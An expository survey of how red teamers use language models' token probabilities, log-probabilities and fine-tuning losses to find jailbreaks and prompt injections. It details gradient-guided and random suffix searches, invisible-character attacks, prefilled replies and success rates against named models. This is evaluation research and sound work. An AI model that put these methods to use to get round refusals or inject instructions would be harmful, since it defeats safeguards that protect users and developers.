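# Using a language model's own probability estimates to find its failures

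## What a model's probabilities are, and what they are probabilities of

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. Developers who release such models put a lot of effort into finding prompts that make them fail, for example by giving a false answer or helping with something dangerous. Usually a person or another program writes prompts, reads the replies and keeps the prompts that caused failures. The field calls this red teaming, and attackers work in much the same way.

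A language model assigns probabilities to the replies it didn't give as well as the one it did. A tester can also ask the model how sure it is of an answer, or what it would do in some situation. If those numbers are informative, they might lead to a failure sooner than trial and error. But "the model's probability" can mean several things, and a number that is excellent evidence of one may be poor evidence of another.

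### From one token to a whole reply

For each position in the reply the network produces a raw score, or logit, $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. A function named softmax turns the scores into token probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

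Exponentials are always positive, so no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, its sequence probability, is the product of the token probabilities along the way, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In a made-up example, someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then "is" 0.8, and at the third position "Canberra" 0.92, "Sydney" 0.05 and "Melbourne" 0.03. The false reply "It is Sydney" has a sequence probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. Products of hundreds of such factors become too small to handle, so software adds their logarithms instead, which here gives a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.22 − 3.00 = −3.91. Even the most likely replies end up with low probabilities.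 If the top token had a probability of 0.45 at every step, a figure taken from Aboulalaâ, the top seven-token reply would be drawn less than once in 250 samples.

"It is Sydney" is only one way to be wrong. The model could also answer "Sydney", or "Sydney, I think". What a tester usually cares about is the failure probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour in whatever wording. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write it, for replies up to a fixed length, as a sum over every reply that a judge $J$ labels a failure:

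$$\sum_{y:\,J(x,y)=1} p(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a real model, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. Every practical method approximates it or replaces it with something simpler.

### What decoding does to the numbers

Suppose the program draws every token with exactly the probability that the network gave it. This is plain sampling at temperature 1, the only rule that draws exactly from the model's own distribution. In the long run, "It is Sydney" will then make up 2 per cent of the replies. The 0.02 is the rate at which this sampling produces that reply, and since it is not a belief about anything, it cannot be mistaken.

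Deployed systems often choose tokens in ways other than sampling directly from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so a given prompt always gets the same reply. Temperature sampling divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which shifts probability toward the likely tokens when $T$ is below 1 and makes the probabilities more even when $T$ is above 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, and top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the Australian example, these settings greatly change the chance of "Sydney" at the third position.

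| Decoding setting | Chance of "Sydney" |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling, temperature 1 | 0.050 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.165 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.052 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 |

A log-probability therefore tells you how often the model will produce an output under only one sampling setting. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), the values that OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-4 described the distribution before any sampling rule was applied. A developer who read a probability of 0.05 from those values while running the service at temperature 0.5 would overstate the real rate about seventeenfold. Refusal rates also depend on the sampling settings, enough that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes starting each reply greedily, checking whether it looks like a refusal, and sampling at high temperature only if it does not.

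### Being right, and predicting oneself

The probability that a model says "Canberra" is different from the probability that Canberra is the right answer, and the gap between them can be large in long answers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem in which the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The tokens of the final answer can be highly likely given the faulty steps, even though the answer is wrong.

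Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the distinction with a coin that favours heads. A model that imitates text will write "heads" about as often as people do, copying any bias they have. A model whose training rewards the best single guess should say "heads" every time, because that is most often right. Neither frequency is the coin's actual bias, and getting that requires asking the model for the number. They conclude that much of what the literature labels overconfidence is "a category error". They recommend using probabilities that the model states in words, though they concede that these are often poorly calibrated today.

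A third quantity is the model's belief about its own behaviour, meaning the answer it gives when asked whether it would get a question right or comply with a request. "Belief" here refers only to this output and implies nothing about an inner state. Unlike the production probability, this answer can be wrong, because it is a claim about that probability. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to draw from distributions specified in the prompt. For five of six common families, the model identified the family and parameters correctly nearly every time. Yet for a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, it put a probability of 0.678 on "heads", and larger untrained models sampled no better. The distributions came from the prompt and not from the model's own habits, so this is only an analogy to self-prediction, but it shows that a model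 able to state a rate will not necessarily act at that rate.

### Calibration

The standard test for stated or assigned probabilities is calibration, agreement with observed frequencies. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should turn out correct. To get a single figure they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and average the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

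$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at confidence 0.9 and 55 of 100 right at confidence 0.6, the error is ½ × |0.9 − 0.80| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.55| = 0.075.

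*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) applied the measure to Anthropic's models of the time, with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities matched their accuracy well, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened the match. The paper also defined two quantities that later work kept. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering a question correctly, without reference to a particular answer. P(IK) is therefore a prediction about the model's own behaviour, and the researchers checked it against the fraction of correct answers in 30 samples at temperature 1. They also looked briefly at a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which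 rewards replies people prefer. Its calibration looked very poor, although rescaling its probabilities to temperature 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations.

Free-form answers need one more step because a model splits its probability between equivalent wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not, and even base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step. This partly reconciles the optimistic results of 2022 with Wagner and Abend's objection, since calibration holds best while a model is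 still imitating text, and most models that people want to test have been trained beyond that stage.

Calibration matters more for estimating how often a model fails than for finding its failures. Estimating a failure rate requires accurate probabilities, but finding failures only requires a score that ranks failing prompts near the top, which a badly calibrated score can still do. Conversely, a model that assigns every question a confidence equal to its average accuracy has a calibration error near zero, but its scores are useless for choosing what to test.

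### Access, judges and success rates

A tester's access to a model determines what they can measure. White-box access includes the weights, so the tester can compute gradients, which show how the probability of a chosen reply responds to small changes in the network's internal representation of the prompt. Gray-box access provides output probabilities but not the weights. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve ways of estimating uncertainty in this setting. Text-only access provides only the written replies. The tester can still estimate a reply's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the reply appears, but a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 takes 100,000 samples on average to appear once, and repeating the prompt adds no information under greedy decoding.

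*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that some commercial interfaces that offer gray-box access return log-probabilities for the tokens the model generated but don't score a reply the tester supplies. Testers need to score supplied replies when they search for one particular failure.

A judge must also decide which replies count as failures. The judge may be a person, a list of forbidden phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The attack success rate is then the share of attempted requests for which the judge finds a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this rate can depend on the number of replies sampled per request. If a prompt has a failure probability of only 0.01, then 392 samples produce at least one failure 98 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈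 0.98. A study that allows 392 tries per request will therefore report a far higher rate than one that allows a single try on the same model. They also sent 160 plain requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the better-defended models in an earlier comparison. Drawing 50 replies to each request at temperature 2 gave a success rate of 0.83.

Judges err besides. If $\alpha$ is the true failure probability, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected success rate is

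$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge makes a different mix of false alarms and missed failures on each system.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using a model's own numbers to find its failures needs all of the following to hold, at least roughly.

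1. *Failures keep some probability even when the model normally behaves.* Softmax guarantees a positive number, but a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ is positive and of no use to anyone. There has to be enough of it to matter. Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, and under greedy decoding all four had a success rate of 0 per cent. Among the likely alternative replies, however, the probability of a harmful one was 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. For these models the premise looks sound.

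2. *That probability changes gradually enough under small changes to the input to guide a search.* Suppose an edit to the prompt raises the failure probability from one in a billion to one in a million. The replies look the same as before, while the log-probability has risen by 6.9, and a search can follow that rise if further small edits continue it. There is some reason to hope so. The network compresses the prompt into a vector and scores each token against it, so prompts with nearby vectors get similar probabilities. But text changes a whole token at a time, and nothing in the construction ensures that swapping one token leaves the vector nearby. Only experiments can settle this one.

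3. *The searcher can read it.* Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23 per cent of reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 of the top tokens. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives the same ceiling of 20 for Google's Gemini. The first token of a rare failure may well lie below it. For OpenAI's GPT-5 series, a user in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

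4. *The reading is true.* Token probabilities have a head start here, since at temperature 1 they are the frequencies, but what arrives through an interface can still mislead. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and saw the returned values wobble around their averages, although *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* had taken it that GPT-4's would stay the same at every query. And a first-token probability, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out, does not measure the final answer of a model that reasons before it answers. Stated confidence, including a model's verdict on which of two prompts is closer to failure, has the opposite profile: anyone who can type a question can obtain it, and it may simply be false.

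5. *What the searcher scores is the real failure and not a stand-in for it.* The failure probability is a sum that nobody can compute, so searches score something smaller, such as one chosen reply, its opening words or the model's uncertainty. Optimising a stand-in can raise the stand-in alone. A model may begin as if to comply and then refuse, or comply with invented and worthless instructions. The judge at the end will not always catch this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that some hallucinated replies set off false alarms in commonly used judges, and they suspect that attacks built from strings of nonsense characters produce more such replies than others do, which would inflate the success rates of those attacks.

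## Searching for prompts that make a chosen reply more likely

Most searches use the probability of a compliant opening, written in advance, in place of the failure probability. For a harmful request, this opening is usually "Sure, here is" followed by the request rephrased as a statement. The searcher appends extra tokens, called a suffix $s$, to the request $x$ and scores the result by $\log p(o \mid x, s)$, the log-probability of the opening $o$.

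The program then changes the suffix, scores it again and keeps changes that raise the score. The model doesn't have to generate the opening, because one pass of the prompt and opening through the network gives all the token probabilities needed for the score.

If the opening's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, its log-probability rises from −13.8 to −11.5, but 100 replies sampled before the change and 100 after would almost certainly all be refusals. Twelve changes that each triple the probability would raise it from one in a million to about one in two, and a searcher who can read the log-probability can find them one at a time. With only pass-or-fail feedback, the searcher would most likely miss the first seven, even after sampling 100 replies for each.

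### Token swaps guided by gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the white-box attack that most later work uses as its baseline. It searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure" and a restatement of the request. They expected a model that began this way to go on to comply. They did not score a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the model may give another wording a much higher probability. Scoring only "Sure" would be too loose, since a suffix that made the model ignore the request and tell a joke would also raise that score.

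A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, allow about 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to score at every step. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how each swap would change the score. The program uses these estimates to list the 256 most promising replacements at each position, draws 512 swaps at random from that pool, scores them exactly and applies the best one. Over 500 steps, it scores 256,000 suffixes for a single request.

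Zou and colleagues ran a separate attack for each of 100 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 99 per cent of the requests with Vicuna-7B and 56 per cent with the more resistant Llama-2-7B-Chat. When the model had to output an exact harmful sentence, the rates were 88 and 57 per cent. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, uses the same gradients but chooses one position before looking for a swap. It succeeded on only 25 and 3 per cent of the exact sentences, so the search needs a good rule for using the score as well as the score itself.

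In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) call the gradient "a rather weak signal". Their variant tries one swap at every position and then concentrates on the position where the score rose most. With gradients, it needed about half as many scored prompts as the original method on Vicuna-7B, and it still beat the original by about 30 per cent when the swaps were purely random.

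### Random changes scored through an interface

A search that doesn't use gradients doesn't need access to the model's weights, only an interface that returns the probabilities needed for scoring. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used plain random search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their program changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if it makes "Sure" more likely as the first token of the reply. They allowed up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts per request, although one run was usually enough.

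They could score a single word because they also wrote a prompt template by hand, which pushes the model towards the rest of the opening. With suitable prompting, "Sure" also appears among the 20 tokens whose log-probabilities OpenAI's interface returned at the time. They start the search on harder requests from a suffix that worked on an easy one, which they call self-transfer. The full procedure succeeded on 96 per cent of 50 requests with GPT-4 Turbo and 100 per cent with GPT-4o, where success meant a score of ten out of ten from GPT-4 as the judge.

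Hayase and colleagues attempted a harder task, making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce exact harmful sentences. At each step they used an open model, Mistral 7B, to screen 8,192 candidate prompts, and scored only the best 32 with OpenAI's model. They obtained 79.6 per cent of 574 sentences for at most ten cents each, and 86.0 per cent for at most twenty. For 28 per cent of the sentences, the starting prompt worked without any search. But when they optimised suffixes on one open model and tried them on another without using the second model's scores, they obtained none of the sentences with any pair of models they tried.

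In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of random search with 800 to 1,200 invisible characters, so the prompt looks identical to the bare request on screen. The search is coarser with these characters because most of them become a fixed block of three or four tokens, which the program cannot adjust separately. They ran up to five rounds of 10,000 steps, starting each later round from suffixes that had already worked. Success rates on four open models ranged from 80 to 100 per cent, where an attack counted as successful if any of several sampled replies was harmful.

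Most suffixes from these searches are gibberish, and Hayase and colleagues concede that a filter for improbable text would catch theirs. *BayesPrompt* (2026) looks for readable prompts by adding the log probability of the prompt to that of a chosen answer given the prompt, $\log p(q) + \log p(a \mid q)$. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) replaces the stepwise search with a second model that writes prompts to fit a given reply.

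### Fine-tuning loss as a substitute for log-probabilities

Some interfaces withhold log-probabilities, but Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, found another route to them on Google's Gemini models. Google let customers fine-tune a model by uploading pairs of prompts and desired replies, and for each pair it reported a training loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the reply. Labunets and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights, so close to zero that the model stayed practically unchanged. The loss then served as a measurement:

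$$\text{loss}(x, y) \approx K(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

The unknown term $K(x)$ depends on the prompt, which the search changes, so a lower loss need not mean a more likely reply. In tests on ten variants of a prompt at a time, the variant with the lowest reported loss was usually among the few with the highest true log-probability, so the loss is a noisy but usable guide.

They used it for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else. Each of the 40 examples required 90 fine-tuning calls with 1,000 candidates per call, which took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded 82.0 per cent of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 65.3 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 42.5 and 27.5 per cent for the hidden instructions alone.

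Labunets and colleagues ran a control that the other searches lack, repeating the procedure with random numbers in place of the losses. They still got 61.3 and 43.8 per cent, partly because they count each example's best result over 45 steps, which gives even a random search 45 tries. On both models, the loss accounts for a little over half of the improvement, and trying many variants accounts for the rest. They warned Google in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google closed this route by restricting the learning rate and the batch size.

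| Work | Target model | Comparison | Success without the search | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat-7B | Template alone | 0% | 100% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Template alone | 28% | 96% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | GPT-4o | Customised template alone | 72% | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat-7B | Random invisible characters | 2% | 98% |
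| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | Random invisible characters | 0% | 80% |
| Labunets and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Same search, random scores | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Labunets and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Same search, random scores | 43.8% | 65.3% |

Only some later models have been harder to break. Llama 3.1 was the most resistant to the invisible characters, and GPT-4o resisted the template that had broken GPT-3.5 Turbo every time. But when Labunets and colleagues replayed their Gemini 1.0 Pro prompts on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, 86.5 per cent worked, as did 82.5 per cent of the prompts from the random control. They suspect that the newer model is better at following instructions, including an attacker's. The newest targets in these experiments are small open models and Gemini versions from early 2025 or before, so the success rates are weak evidence about the flagship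 models of late 2026.

### Where the score is flat or misleading

This kind of search needs the score to rise in small steps, which depends heavily on the starting point. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead of a prompt designed to produce the sentence, they succeeded on 2 of the first 20 sentences. They contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where the starting point barely matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-4o, where their standard template succeeded on 0 per cent of requests and adding random search hardly helped until they rewrote the template. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, random search alone succeeded on half of the requests, and the rest needed the search to start from a suffix that had worked elsewhere.

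Training can also flatten the score around the kind of prompt the search produces. On R2D2, a model trained specifically against Greedy Coordinate Gradient, random search with self-transfer raised the success rate only from 8 to 12 per cent. A different template that included an example of the unwanted behaviour reached 90 per cent without any search, so a tester who relied on the search alone would have judged the model safe.

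Even when the model's probabilities can guide the search, it may fail because the searcher chose a poor opening for the reply. Gao and colleagues gave their program several first words to choose from, and the ones that worked differed by model. "Sure" and "Here" dominated on Llama 2 and "To" and "I" on Llama 3.1, while successful replies from Mistral-7B often began with "1" or "Title". Longer replies are also harder to produce. Using a 20-token prompt, Hayase and colleagues succeeded on 97.9 per cent of sentences of up to 20 tokens, and far less often on longer ones. When they doubled the prompt length and the budget, they succeeded on all 39 of the longer sentences that had failed.

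Noise in the reported values hides small gains. Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068 in the log-probability, or about 7 per cent in the probability. The best and worst prompts that their program kept as candidates usually differed by at least 3 in log-probability, so the noise rarely affected which ones it discarded. Noise would matter more in a search that was making little progress.

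The score also applies only to the model that computes it. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on four open models and tested it on commercial models throughout the search. The success rate on the commercial models rose with the score in the first half of the run, then fell in the second half as the score levelled off. They interpreted this as overfitting to the four open models.

### Compliant openings without harmful replies

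Even a search that works perfectly only makes the opening likely. The failure probability splits into two parts, according to whether the reply begins with the opening:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid x) = p(o \mid x)\,P(\text{failure} \mid x, o) + \bigl(1 - p(o \mid x)\bigr)\,P(\text{failure} \mid x, \text{not } o)$$

The search raises $p(o \mid x)$, but the other two terms may rise or fall. The result therefore depends on how often the model goes on to comply after giving the opening.

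Once a reply began with the chosen opening, the models of 2024 often went on to comply nearly always. Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of the reply themselves, which in effect sets $p(o \mid x)$ to one. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with their template and reported 100 per cent success on every Claude model they tried, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result for Claude 2.1 is less clear, because it took up to 100 attempts per request and the judge gave several false positives.

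However, making a compliant opening more likely does not always produce a harmful reply. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a suffix that gave the compliant opening a probability above 60 per cent on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model. The search had almost reached its target, yet the model completed the reply harmlessly. They also saw models refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway, a failure that a score based on the opening would miss.

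Early success rates could include replies that opened compliantly but then contained nothing useful. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, an attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal".

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sampled many replies at each step of a search and had a judge grade the harm in each one from 0 to 1. The replies fell roughly into refusals, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. Refusals became rarer as the search went on, but the share of the remaining replies that were seriously harmful hardly changed. This suggests that searching with this score gets past refusals, while the harmfulness of the resulting replies depends on the model.

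### Scoring the model's own replies

The opening of a reply may be a poor proxy for the whole, so Geisler and colleagues score the replies the model actually writes. They look for the suffix that maximises the judge's expected rating over those replies. If the judge's ratings are well calibrated, this expected rating equals the probability of failure. At each step, their program collects a few replies, has the judge rate them, and changes the suffix to make the replies with above-average ratings more likely and the others less likely.

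This brings back the problem with pass-or-fail feedback. At the start, nearly every reply is a refusal, and the judge's ratings are close to 0 or 1. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep the compliant opening as one of up to four replies they score, along with a random reply, the greedy reply and the most likely harmful reply found so far. The opening in effect guides the search until it finds a real failure that can guide it instead.

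In one run against Llama 3 8B, a randomly sampled reply turned harmful at step 7 and the greedy reply at step 17. From then on, the compliant opening became less likely again, even though the attack was working. A search that scored prompts only by the probability of that opening would have rated the later prompts as worse.

On 200 harmful requests, judged by the model's greedy reply, the new objective raised the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient from 35 to 73 per cent on Llama 3 8B and from 32 to 56 per cent on Llama 2 7B. On a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when harmful text starts to form, the rate rose from 2 per cent with the fixed opening to 23 per cent with the judged replies. For some requests, Geisler and colleagues already had a harmful reply from the unprotected model and could start from it, and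 success on that subset reached 50 per cent. With the old objective, a better fixed opening, one that the model is likely to produce and then follow with harmful content, reached only 14 per cent.

Most of the improvement comes from how the program chooses between candidate suffixes. Random swaps selected using the judged objective beat gradient-guided swaps selected using the fixed opening by a large margin. This agrees with what Hayase and colleagues found about gradients, and it suggests that a tester with limited time should work on the score first.

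When Beyer and colleagues tracked the judged objective in the same way, they again saw fewer refusals but little change in how harmful the compliant replies were. They could not explain why.

They also question how much searching is worth doing. One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient takes as much computation as sampling about 92 replies of 256 tokens each, yet the standard attack samples only one reply at the end. Taking fewer steps and sampling 100 to 200 replies produced as much harm with as little as a hundredth of the computation. The number of replies can also change which of two models the attack succeeds on more often. After 250 steps and with one reply per request, the success rate was 20 per cent on Gemma 3 1B and 37 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, the rates were 87 and 79 per cent, respectively.

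Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B allow a direct comparison with trial and error:

| Suffix | Replies per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 46% |
| None | 1,000 | 65% |
| 5 steps towards the compliant opening | 50 | 46% |
| 250 steps towards the compliant opening | 50 | 79% |

The five steps brought no improvement, while sampling 1,000 replies to the bare request took only about as much compute as eleven steps. When compute is limited and a model fails this readily, resampling is a better use of it than a short search for the opening. The case for using the score is much stronger when failures are rare, such as the exact sentences that Hayase and colleagues were looking for.

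Beyer and colleagues also tried choosing suffixes that spread the probability of the first token as evenly as possible, so that sampling would produce many different kinds of reply. This objective needs neither an opening nor a judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 replies per request, it reached 64 per cent after five steps and 84 per cent after 250. With one reply per request it did worse than the fixed opening, and on the model with circuit breakers it reached 7 per cent, against 11 for the opening. However, it reached 55 per cent on a version of Llama 2 trained to go back to refusing after a compliant start. They conjecture that this training covered only one kind of compliant opening, and that the more varied replies fell outside it.

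## Measuring the probability of harmful replies behind a refusal

Instead of changing the prompt, a tester can keep it fixed and ask how much of the model's probability lies on harmful replies, even when the reply it gives is a refusal. Because replies can be long, practical methods often have the judge label only the first $L$ tokens. The chance that it labels them harmful is the prompt's harmful continuation probability, $H_L$. In a made-up example, a model receives a harmful request and starts its reply in one of six ways:

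| First token | Second token | Probability of both | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (0.55) | "can't" (0.80) | 0.44 | Harmless |
| "I" (0.55) | "can" (0.20) | 0.11 | Harmful |
| "Here" (0.30) | "is" (0.70) | 0.21 | Harmful |
| "Here" (0.30) | "are" (0.30) | 0.09 | Harmless |
| "To" (0.15) | "make" (0.60) | 0.09 | Harmful |
| "To" (0.15) | "stay" (0.40) | 0.06 | Harmless |

Greedy decoding takes "I" and then "can't", so a tester sees a refusal every time. Yet the harmful branches have a total probability of 0.41, so about two replies in five would follow one of them under plain sampling. A model that put 0.98 on "I can't" would look the same under greedy decoding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes prompts with a hidden harmful probability of 1 to 10 per cent, which a greedy test measures as zero. But for prompts that models answered harmlessly without refusing, *Refusal-Gated Decoding*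 found that only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of samples were harmful, even at temperature 2.

### Bounded Continuation Analysis

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible eight-token openings. Kapoor and colleagues look only at the likeliest ones, in a method they call Bounded Continuation Analysis:

1. Compute the probability of every possible next token after the prompt.
2. Keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a share $\alpha$, but never more than $k$ tokens.
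3. Append each kept token to the text and repeat until the openings are $L$ tokens long.
4. Have a judge label each opening.
5. Add up the sequence probabilities of the openings labelled harmful.

They don't rescale the kept probabilities, and they count everything discarded as unknown, so the result is a lower bound on $H_L$ if one accepts the judge's labels.

With $\alpha = 0.99$, $k = 2$ and $L = 8$, the tree has at most 256 openings, and the model can process each level as one batch. If every step keeps 99 per cent of the probability, the tree holds at least 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. But this guarantee fails wherever two tokens are not enough to reach 0.99. In the example above, "I" and "Here" together have a probability of 0.85, so the cap removes "To" and the estimate is 0.32 instead of 0.41. If the top two tokens had a combined probability of 0.90 at every step, the tree would cover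 only 43 per cent. The cap probably also removes a larger share of other replies than of refusals, because refusals are repetitive enough that two tokens often capture them, while other replies can start in many ways.

With a cap of two, the tester also needs only the two highest token probabilities at each step. In principle, a gray-box interface would be enough if it returned those probabilities and let the tester write the start of the reply.

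Kapoor and colleagues tested 100 plain requests, which all four models refused under greedy decoding. They also tested each request in 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest probability of a harmful reply across the templates.

| Target model | Plain request | Highest over 18 templates | Rank correlation with sampled failures | Gain from top-ranked template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.53 | 6.7 times |
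| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.72 | 4.9 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.73 | 7.4 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.61 | 2.6 times |

Mistral looks about fifty times worse than the Qwen models on the plain requests, but slightly better with templates. A low probability of a harmful reply to one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone rewrites that prompt. The attack success rate separates the models less well here. It reached 100 per cent for every model except Llama, where it was 76.7 per cent, because a request counted as broken if any template ever produced a harmful reply.

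The last two columns show whether the number predicts failures. For 30 of the requests, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 full replies for each of the 18 templates and had a different judge label them. Prompts with more harmful probability in the tree tended to fail more often, even after they allowed for some requests being easier to break and some templates being stronger. When they picked the top-ranked template for each request, failures were 2.6 to 7.4 times as frequent as with a template chosen at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, since a tester could also try each template a few times and keep the best. Even so, the score clearly helps predict failures that a greedy reply doesn't show.

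### Using the score inside a prompt search

Kapoor and colleagues also used the score in Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a search in which one language model rewrites a prompt in several ways and a judge decides which rewrites to keep. They replaced the judge's rating with the probability of a harmful reply from the eight-token tree, and ran both versions of the search 120 times on each of four models.

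| Target model | Judge guides and selects | Tree score guides, judge selects | Tree score guides and selects | Either search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% | 51.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% | 74.2% |

The tree score guided the search about as well as the judge did, and a little better on three models. The two searches also succeeded on different requests. On Llama, 21.6 per cent of runs succeeded only with the tree score and 19.6 per cent only with the judge. But running both takes twice the budget, and a second judge-guided run from a different random start would also have found some new failures, so the tree score may explain only part of the higher combined success rate. In PAIR, a simpler search that refines one prompt step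 by step, the tree score did slightly better than the judge on one model and worse on the other three.

The tree score was a poor way to choose the final prompt on every model. On Llama, 58.3 per cent of the searches found a working prompt, but choosing by score selected a working one in only 24.1 per cent. The judge required a full reply that earned ten out of ten for harmfulness, while the score was based on only the first eight tokens. Testers should use the score to decide where to search, then sample full replies before choosing a final prompt.

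### What eight tokens can show

The first eight tokens of a reply are usually enough to recognise a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals from Qwen2.5 began "I'm sorry, but I". A different opening does not always lead to a harmful reply. At temperature 2, 43 per cent of the samples for refused requests diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those were refusals in other words.

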